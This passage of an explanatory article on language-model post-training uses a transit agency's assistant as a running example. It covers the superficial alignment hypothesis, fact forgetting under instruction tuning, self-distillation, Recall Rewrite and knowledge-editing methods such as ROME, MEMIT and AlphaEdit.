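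Neither test checks whether the answer is correct. If a rider asks for a route in under 20 words and the model gives a 15-word route to the wrong station, the answer passes. The agency also needs its own questions with known answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

After LIMA succeeded with 1,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, the agency needs only enough examples to teach the format.

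Supporters also point out that a base model can follow many instructions when its prompt contains a few good examples, and that LoRA can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. Comparisons of base and tuned models also suggest a small change. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that these comparisons found that tuning mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts this account for much of chat behaviour but argues that reasoning may involve a deeper change.

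Counting changed tokens can understate the effect of tuning. For example, changing only "14" in "Take bus 14 to Central Station" sends the rider to the wrong place.

The main challenge came from an experiment on data size. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where they had that many. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores followed a power law,

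P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. Such a curve can't continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but the gains continued over the range they tested.

They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of new school mathematics problems correctly, and the mathematics version answered 46.5% correctly. But when GPT-4o judged which response was better, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because preference comparisons can reward a good chat style even when the answer is wrong.

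As the data grew, formatting mistakes mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. For the agency, a hundred examples might establish how a route should look, but planning journeys with three changes could take thousands. The result shows that a few examples are not always enough, but it does not establish where the reasoning came from. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have improved their reasoning or merely learned to apply reasoning they already had.

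### Measuring adaptation by program length

Part of the dispute comes from loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capability". In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measure of length. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score,

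C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

and write C(T_δ | θ) for the shortest program that can also use a model's weights θ, without counting their length. The hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large, while C(T_δ | θ) is small.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, so a text takes up about −log₂ of its probability in bits. "Bus 14", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, takes up about 3.3 bits, which is the loss of 2.303 divided by ln 2. Text to which the model already assigns a high probability therefore adds few bits to the program.

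With an empty prompt, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs improved it little further.

These figures fit both Raghavendra and colleagues' curve and the hypothesis. The model gets most of its score from a little information, and each further point takes more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reconcile the two by making the score part of the definition, but they set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. Their version is more precise than the original but harder to refute.

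Pretraining was necessary. The best score on the mathematics problems was 1.1% for a randomly initialised OLMo 3 7B and 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval the random model reached 26.6%, probably because even poor text can satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas. The pretrained model reached 68.5%, but it needed about 3 megabytes, roughly five times as much as for its best mathematics score. Precise instruction following was therefore not easier to adapt to than mathematics, although the hypothesis treats format as the simple part.

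After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference because the model already performed near its best. The best scores also rose. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mathematics score went from 58.4% to 82.8%. By this measure, post-training did more than make existing performance easier to reach, although a better program might have raised the pretrained model's score. Post-training also included training data for both tests, which could explain some of the effect.

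The researchers mostly used checkpoints from the first pretraining stage, before the stage in which the OLMo 3 team deliberately added instructions and reasoning examples. A finished base model has already had some practice at answering, so if it needs few further examples, ordinary web text may not be the only reason.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

In their May 2026 position paper *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu argue that the name of a training method doesn't reveal whether it adds a capability. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it could practically produce before training, given limited sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the accessible support.

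Their argument treats training as a reweighting of the original model's probabilities. Let p₀ be the probability of a response under the base model, and give each response an energy E, which is lower for responses that training favours. The reweighted probability is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(−E(x, y) / β)

where β controls how closely the new model stays to the old. For supervised training, they set E to −β log(p_demo / p₀), where p_demo is the response's probability among the demonstrations. The exponential then equals p_demo / p₀, p₀ cancels, and the result is p_demo, the distribution that the supervised loss aims to match. If a good route has a probability of 0.05 before training and 0.8 in the demonstrations, training must multiply it by 16. As p₀ approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit and reweighting stops being a useful description.

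The airport question looks like elicitation, because the agency's tests showed that the base model could already give a route. Suppose instead that the agency used its journey planner to write demonstrations for journeys with three changes, and that the base model had never got such journeys right in thousands of attempts. If the tuned model then solved new journeys of that kind, supervised training would have created a capability. OLMo 3's improvement on MATH could involve both elicitation and new capability, since stronger reasoning models wrote many of its demonstrations. To separate the two, researchers would need to sample the base model many times on the same MATH problems.

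The boundary depends on the sampling budget, since a behaviour too rare to appear in 100 samples may well appear in 10,000. Li and Liu accept this and don't offer a single way to measure accessible support. Anyone who claims that training created a capability should therefore state how extensively they searched for it before training.

### How tuning changes what a model reads out

A model can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on German texts written by people or by AI. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round.

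Post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock measured this with d′, the number of standard deviations separating the answers for the two kinds of text. Zero means no separation, and a negative value means the order is reversed. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change occurred during supervised training.

To locate the change, he joined the lower layers of one version of the model to the upper layers of another, and copied internal states between versions at specific positions in the prompt. The weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle layers onward, the states at the question after the text carried the change, not those at the text itself. Post-training had mostly altered how the model used its information about the text to answer the question.

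Post-training helped on another task, in which the models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Germany". Probes could detect whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. These results largely support the hypothesis that the models have the information before tuning. They also weaken the idea that tuning affects only style, because it changed the models' answers, and did so through early or middle layers. The evidence covers only a few kinds of judgment, and Laubrock cannot share the German texts, though others can repeat the test of negated statements.

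He also ran a training experiment that added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to take human messages for AI and AI messages for human. The same could happen if the agency taught its assistant to recognise urgent complaints using only emails and then ran it on chat, so the held-out test should contain both emails and chat messages.

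## What instruction tuning does to the facts a model knows

The agency could try to correct the fare during instruction tuning by adding the question "How much is an adult single?" and the answer "$3.00" to its demonstrations. A short training run will probably have little effect, because models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. A longer run can teach the model the fare, but if the data contains many new facts, the model starts to make mistakes on facts it used to get right.

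### Slow to learn, costly once learned

Gekhman and colleagues showed both effects in 2024. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each for up to 50 epochs. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it knew from pretraining. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. With more training, the model learned the unknown examples too, and its test accuracy fell.

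A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the data is unknown and the model learns all of it, the last term subtracts about 4 points from accuracy. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data.

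Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the tuned model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered 58.7% of the test questions, so it got only 36% of all the questions right. The model avoided many errors but also withheld some answers it would have got right.

### The experiment with 16,000 facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on newer open models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on held-out facts it also knew well. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of these right. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points.

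| What they trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below the runs with only known facts.

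Training only the attention layers kept the model from forgetting old facts because it learned almost no new ones. It still learned the format and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. The agency could use this method to teach the assistant how to lay out a route, but not what the fare is. The two larger models still forgot facts when all the attention weights were trained, and avoided forgetting only when training was limited to a single type of attention matrix.

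### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while holding it close to an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They froze a copy as the "teacher" and continued training the original, the "student", on all 16,000 facts. For each token of the response, the loss is

loss = −log P(correct token) + λ × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

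The first term is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, and the second is a KL penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting from the teacher. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities, computed from their raw scores divided by the temperature τ. The study used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

Suppose the fare question has only two possible answers, and the teacher gives $2.50 a probability of 0.9 and $3.00 a probability of 0.1. Ordinary tuning pushes the probability of $3.00 towards 1. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the combined loss is lowest when that probability is 0.55, halfway between the demonstration's 1 and the teacher's 0.1. At the study's temperature of 0.5, the loss is lowest at about 0.63. Greedy decoding would then produce the new fare, but with ordinary random sampling, more than a third of answers could still be $2.50. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the models didn't know, not facts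 that had changed, so an old fare to which the model gives a high probability may be harder to replace than their results suggest.

The penalty works mainly through the teacher's most probable tokens. In a smaller experiment where ordinary tuning caused a drop of about 10 points, applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens reduced the drop to about 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. Limiting how much the weights change was also much less effective. LoRA, for example, ended at 83.4% on the held-out facts in the main experiment, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation.

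*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method under the same name, in which the teacher has the correct response in its prompt. Such a teacher would favour $3.00 and wouldn't pull the student back towards $2.50. Averaged over tool use and three science subjects, this method beat ordinary tuning on all four models tested. But it protected older abilities only slightly better than ordinary tuning did. After training on tool use, the models averaged less than one point higher on five general benchmarks than with ordinary tuning.

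To test data more realistic than a set in which half the facts are unknown, Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Held-out factual accuracy ended at 79.5% under ordinary tuning, 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs, compared with 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the base model's answers to reference answers 38.8% of the time. This rose to 50.5% after ordinary tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training.

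These differences are less certain than those in the main experiment. The preference scores vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation and ordinary tuning are about equal in quality. The factual test had only 229 questions. The base model scored about 82% on it, and ordinary tuning lowered that score by 2.6 points, or about six questions.

### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may learn to guess, because every demonstration gives a confident answer, even to questions the model can't answer. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar names, because the model represents those names in similar ways.

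To separate these possible causes, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same. If habit were the cause, both kinds of name should do equal damage. If capacity were the cause, a large enough number of random identifiers should do as much damage as realistic names.

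Training on facts about a million invented places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, and by no more than 4 points when they had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues also tried partly random names, and accuracy on real places fell further when the base model's internal representations of the names were more similar to those of real cities.

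| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with a simplified picture of memory, in which the model represents each name as a list of numbers, its key, and links the key to an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

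change = η × (push towards the new answer) × (new key · old key)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The formula predicts the order of the rows in the table but not the size of the losses. Similarity rises by about 60% from the first row to the last, while the loss grows fivefold. By the same reasoning, teaching the assistant about a new stop at Mill Lane could disturb what it knows about Mill Road.

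Errors also spread through similar wording. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning questions about invented people and then varied the questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words.

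The experiment with invented places tested the model only on held-out facts it used to get right, so it does not rule out the habit explanation for every kind of error. A tuned model may also guess more readily at questions it could never answer.

### Forgotten facts that come back

A model that answers a question wrongly after tuning may still know the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people with randomly chosen attributes. Recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost any of the new ones. Recall then recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the training data contained none of the old ones. It later declined slowly.

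Palit and colleagues argue that early training shifts the model's internal states for all the old facts in one common direction, towards the new answers, which hides the old facts without erasing them. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, training alone did not bring back the old facts, but removing the single largest component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of them. The only pretrained model they tested was this small one.

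In other cases the model still gives the right answer, but in a form the test rejects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions. The model's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz that requires an exact match, fell from 65% to 44%. Of 300 answers that went from right to wrong, 77% were in the wrong format or too wordy, and putting four solved examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Such errors explain less of the loss that Kaplan and colleagues found, since their training and test questions had the same format. Still, the agency should repeat any failed question with solved examples before it concludes that tuning erased a route.

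### Recall Rewrite

Another approach is to change the data instead of the training. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote demonstrations so that they contained only claims the base model could already recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, treats each demonstration as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the response into single claims and marks those that require factual knowledge. Claims that the prompt already supplies don't count.
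2. It writes five questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim stays if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

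Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,467 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset, with Qwen3 4B as the base model. The procedure removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims, turned 302 responses into refusals and cost $44. One response correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so the rewriter removed the 85% figure.

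Becker and colleagues compared the method with two earlier ones. *FLAME* (2024) replaces human responses to factual questions with the base model's own, on the assumption that these contain only what it knows. UNIT-cut, a variant of the UNIT method introduced in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), removes claims in which the model has low confidence. They also tried Evidence Rewrite, which starts from the base model's response and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.

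Each tuned model then described 500 varied entities (the WildHalu test) and wrote biographies of 500 people. Each cell below gives the WildHalu result first and the biography result second.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2 / 4 | 8,059 / 5,061 | 76.6% / 36.0% | 74.4 / 34.1 |
| *FLAME* | 6 / 6 | 7,882 / 5,066 | 73.0% / 34.0% | 74.4 / 33.4 |
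| UNIT-cut | 0 / 3 | 8,111 / 5,043 | 81.2% / 45.1% | 79.4 / 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 / 6 | 7,842 / 3,663 | 80.1% / 42.3% | 78.3 / 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 / 252 | 6,157 / 2,561 | 84.2% / 56.2% | 84.1 / 76.4 |

FLAME did no better than training on the original responses, probably because a base model also invents facts, which the tuned model then learns from. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but its biographies contained about half as many supported claims in total as those from the original data.

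### Why counting refusals as correct flatters the method

FActScore is the average percentage of supported claims per question, and it counts a refusal as 100% supported. A model that refused every request would therefore score 100. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 on the biographies, but 50.4 of those points come from its 252 refusals. In the 248 biographies it wrote, an average of about 52% of the claims are supported.

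Even 52% is not directly comparable with the other models' scores, because the refusals removed many of the hardest people. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people whom both the Recall Rewrite model and the ordinarily tuned model wrote about. For these people, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 49% were true. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, so 56% were true. This improvement of about 8 points is much smaller than the 42-point gain in FActScore.

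Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people the tuned model refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true, and most were true for only one person. On WildHalu, however, 8 of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that the ordinary model described well. The tuned model also refused 30 of the 541 requests in IFEval, mostly for creative writing. The rewriting step may have caused some of these refusals. It turned seven responses, including one to a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food had eaten pizza, into refusals without having rejected any of their claims.

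Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals at 302. With only known claims, the model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were supported. With an equal mix of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and 39.5% of claims were supported. With only unknown claims, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. This supports the habit explanation for guessing, since the model refused often only when the other demonstrations stayed within its knowledge. It also suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The responses in the three datasets differed somewhat in length, which could account for part of the effect.

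### When to remove a fact, keep it or supply it another way

**The agency should remove unknown facts when the demonstrations are meant to teach behaviour.** It can identify them with SLiCK for short answers and use Recall Rewrite for longer ones. It should keep facts the model only partly knows. Gekhman and colleagues got 43.6% test accuracy from training on MaybeKnown facts alone, compared with 40.5% from HighlyKnown facts alone. If checking every claim costs too much, stopping early or training only attention weights limits the damage. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) offers a way to keep doubtful claims in the data but train less strongly on them.

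A filter based on recall doesn't check whether a fact is current. If the call-centre logs predate the fare rise, Recall Rewrite would keep $2.50, which the model recalls, and remove $3.00 wherever it appeared. The agency has to check dates separately.

**New facts can stay in the tuning data, with regularisation, when the model must know them without looking them up.** The names and locations of stations on a new line might qualify, since they rarely change. The agency should use self-distillation and include known facts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues found that a small set of new facts did much more harm when the data had no known facts of that type. The order of the examples also matters. When they trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the data, it was more accurate than when they shuffled the same examples, and almost as accurate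 as a model trained only on known facts. Testing the model on old facts before and after tuning would show whether these measures worked.

**A fact that changes often or must be exact should be supplied another way.** The adult fare is one such fact. If the agency uses retrieval, each demonstration should contain a fare page, a question and an answer taken from the page. The model then learns to read the fare instead of memorising it, and the agency can vary the amounts so that the model doesn't default to one fare. If the assistant can't use retrieval, the remaining options are a knowledge edit or further training on many documents that state the new fare.

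## Knowledge editing: how one fact is rewritten

A knowledge edit changes a single fact in a model's answers. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (adult single, costs, $2.50), and the edit replaces the old object with a new one, here $3.00. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, state the goal as two conditions on the edited model M′:

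M′(Q) = new answer, and M′(Q′) = M(Q′) for every other question Q′

The second condition is too strict if taken literally, because a rider who asks "What do I pay for one adult ride?" should also get $3.00. An edit therefore needs the right scope as well as the right answer.

The most studied approach is locate-then-edit, which looks for the part of the network that recalls facts and rewrites its weights with an explicit formula. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all work this way.

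### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. A state is the list of numbers the model holds for one token after one layer. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

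1. In the clean run, the software records every state.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, it keeps the noise but copies one state back from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes probable again in the third run, the restored state carried information about the fact. The score for each state is

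indirect effect = P(answer | noise, state restored) − P(answer | noise)

For a similar Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately at that token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

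They concluded that recall happens in two steps. When the model processes the last token of the subject, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add stored information about that subject. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. With the prompt "An adult single costs", the first step would happen at "single".

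### A feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming state into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second, W, turns the key into the value, v = Wk, which the network adds to the state. If the key represents a subject and the value encodes its properties, W stores links between subjects and facts.

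The same matrix W stores facts about many subjects, so Meng and colleagues treat it as a linear associative memory, meaning that Wk ≈ v for a large set of pairs (k, v). Each fact is spread across the whole matrix, so the agency can't enter the new fare by overwriting a single cell. Any change to W that alters the output for one key also alters it for overlapping keys. Kaplan and colleagues used the same idea to explain why training on invented places damaged recall of real ones with similar names.

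### ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one new key-value pair into one feed-forward layer. It first finds the key k* for the subject. ROME's software generates 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts the subject after each, and averages the keys the layer produces at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the subject.

The next step is to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The software substitutes a trial vector z for the layer's output at that token and adjusts z by gradient descent, leaving the weights alone. It minimises

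loss(z) = mean of −log P(new object | prefix + prompt, z) + KL(model with z ‖ original model)

The first term makes "$3.00" probable after "An adult single costs", with random prefixes placed before the prompt. The second keeps the model's predictions for "An adult single is a" close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still treats the subject as a kind of ticket.

Finally, ROME changes W so that k* produces v*. Let the columns of K be the other keys, and let C = KKᵀ summarise how strongly they use each direction. Nobody can list every key from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The edited matrix is

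W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This matrix satisfies W′k* = v* with the smallest possible total squared error on the stored pairs. The change is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row.

A small example shows what C does. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the layer has five other keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). Then C is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1). The subject's key is k* = (1, 1), and the edit should make its output v* = (2, 1). At present Wk* = (1, 1), so the output is short by (1, 0). Writing matrices row by row, the calculation is:

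- C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Λ = (1, 0) / 1.25 = (0.8, 0)
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]]
- W′ = [[1.2, 0.8], [0, 1]]
- W′k* = (1.2 + 0.8, 1) = (2, 1)

The edit changes the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.2 and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 0.8. Over all five keys, the squared disturbance is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80. An edit that ignored C would add [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]]. It would also map k* to (2, 1), but the squared disturbance would be 4 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.25.

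The formula minimises total disturbance over a sample of text, but this doesn't protect any particular fact. The output for another key k changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the output for a key close to k* changes nearly as much as the output for k*. "Adult single" and "child single" end in the same token and mean similar things. If their keys are close, an edit that raises the adult fare could raise the child fare too.

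A successful edit also changes what the model writes in contexts other than the sentence used to make the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister. The edit did not change the model's answer about another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it placed in astronomy both before and after.

ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The agency would need a second edit for riders who ask which ticket costs $3.00. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and left large-scale updating to its successor.

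### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

That successor is MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used to insert up to 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. ROME requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. Let K₁ hold the new keys, M₁ the values they should produce, and R = M₁ − WK₁ the difference from what they produce now. The change is

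Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a constant λ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit preserves old associations.

With the numbers from the ROME example and C₀ = diag(4, 1), the weight change is about [[0.11, 0.44], [0, 0]], and the output for k* is (1.56, 1) instead of the target (2, 1). Making λ ten times smaller divides C₀ by ten and gives (1.93, 1). A smaller λ brings the edit closer to its target but disturbs old associations more.

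MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the states after each step because a change in one layer affects all the later ones.

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, call the two stages optimisation and spreading. They argue that many edits fail in the second stage because the changed weights don't quite reproduce the good state that the search found. They therefore repeat the edit on the edited model until the weights reproduce that state closely. With MEMIT this took two rounds on GPT-J and four on GPT-2 XL, but on Llama 2 7B a second round ruined the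 edits from the first. To protect related facts, they also include one in the search. For example, when the edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad, the search also includes the fact that Apple makes the iPhone 11.

Facts edited together can also conflict. The list can't contain two objects for the same subject and relation, so the agency couldn't enter both a peak and an off-peak price for "adult single". Even compatible facts interfere if they share a subject. MEMIT computes each key from the subject alone, so the price of an adult single and how long it is valid have the same key. One matrix can't give two outputs for one key, so the least-squares solution approximates their average.

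Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse the general case in *EAMET*. When facts are edited jointly, the change made for each one is a weighted mixture of the changes intended for all of them, and the weights on the other facts grow as more facts share its subject. The mixture does little harm if facts with similar keys also need similar changes, so EAMET searches for values whose similarities to one another match those of the keys.

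### AlphaEdit: leaving preserved keys alone

ROME and MEMIT weigh damage to old associations against the success of the edit. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts the edit to directions that the preserved keys don't use. Let P be the projection matrix that removes from a vector everything lying along the preserved keys. For such a key, Pk = 0. If the software applies the change as ΔP instead of Δ, then

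(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk

and the output for k stays the same, whatever Δ is. Dai and colleagues write the equivalent requirement as ΔC = 0.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose every preserved key is (1, 0). Then P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and the exact edit within the remaining direction adds [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The output for k* = (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the output for (1, 0) doesn't change. With the original five keys, ROME would have moved that second output by 0.2.

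But those five keys included (0, 1), and preserving that key too would leave the edit no direction to write in. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit lets edits write in the directions that ordinary text barely uses. Because ordinary text may still use them slightly, the protection is approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample. AlphaEdit is mainly meant for making one edit after another, so it also tries to preserve the facts that earlier edits wrote.

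### Where tracing finds a fact and where to edit it

Locate-then-edit is based on the idea that a fact should be easiest to change where the model stores it. To support this, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 18, within the range that tracing had picked out. These averages don't show whether tracing a particular fact finds the best layer for editing it.

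In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested the idea fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still worked. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

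ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure must come from that one layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with reworded prompts, a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods. They also tried different editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

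They suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds to the information built up by earlier layers, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh the others' contributions. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. This is close to a conjecture in the ROME paper that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. If so, the traced layer is where pretraining happened to put the fact, and editing other layers would work just as well.

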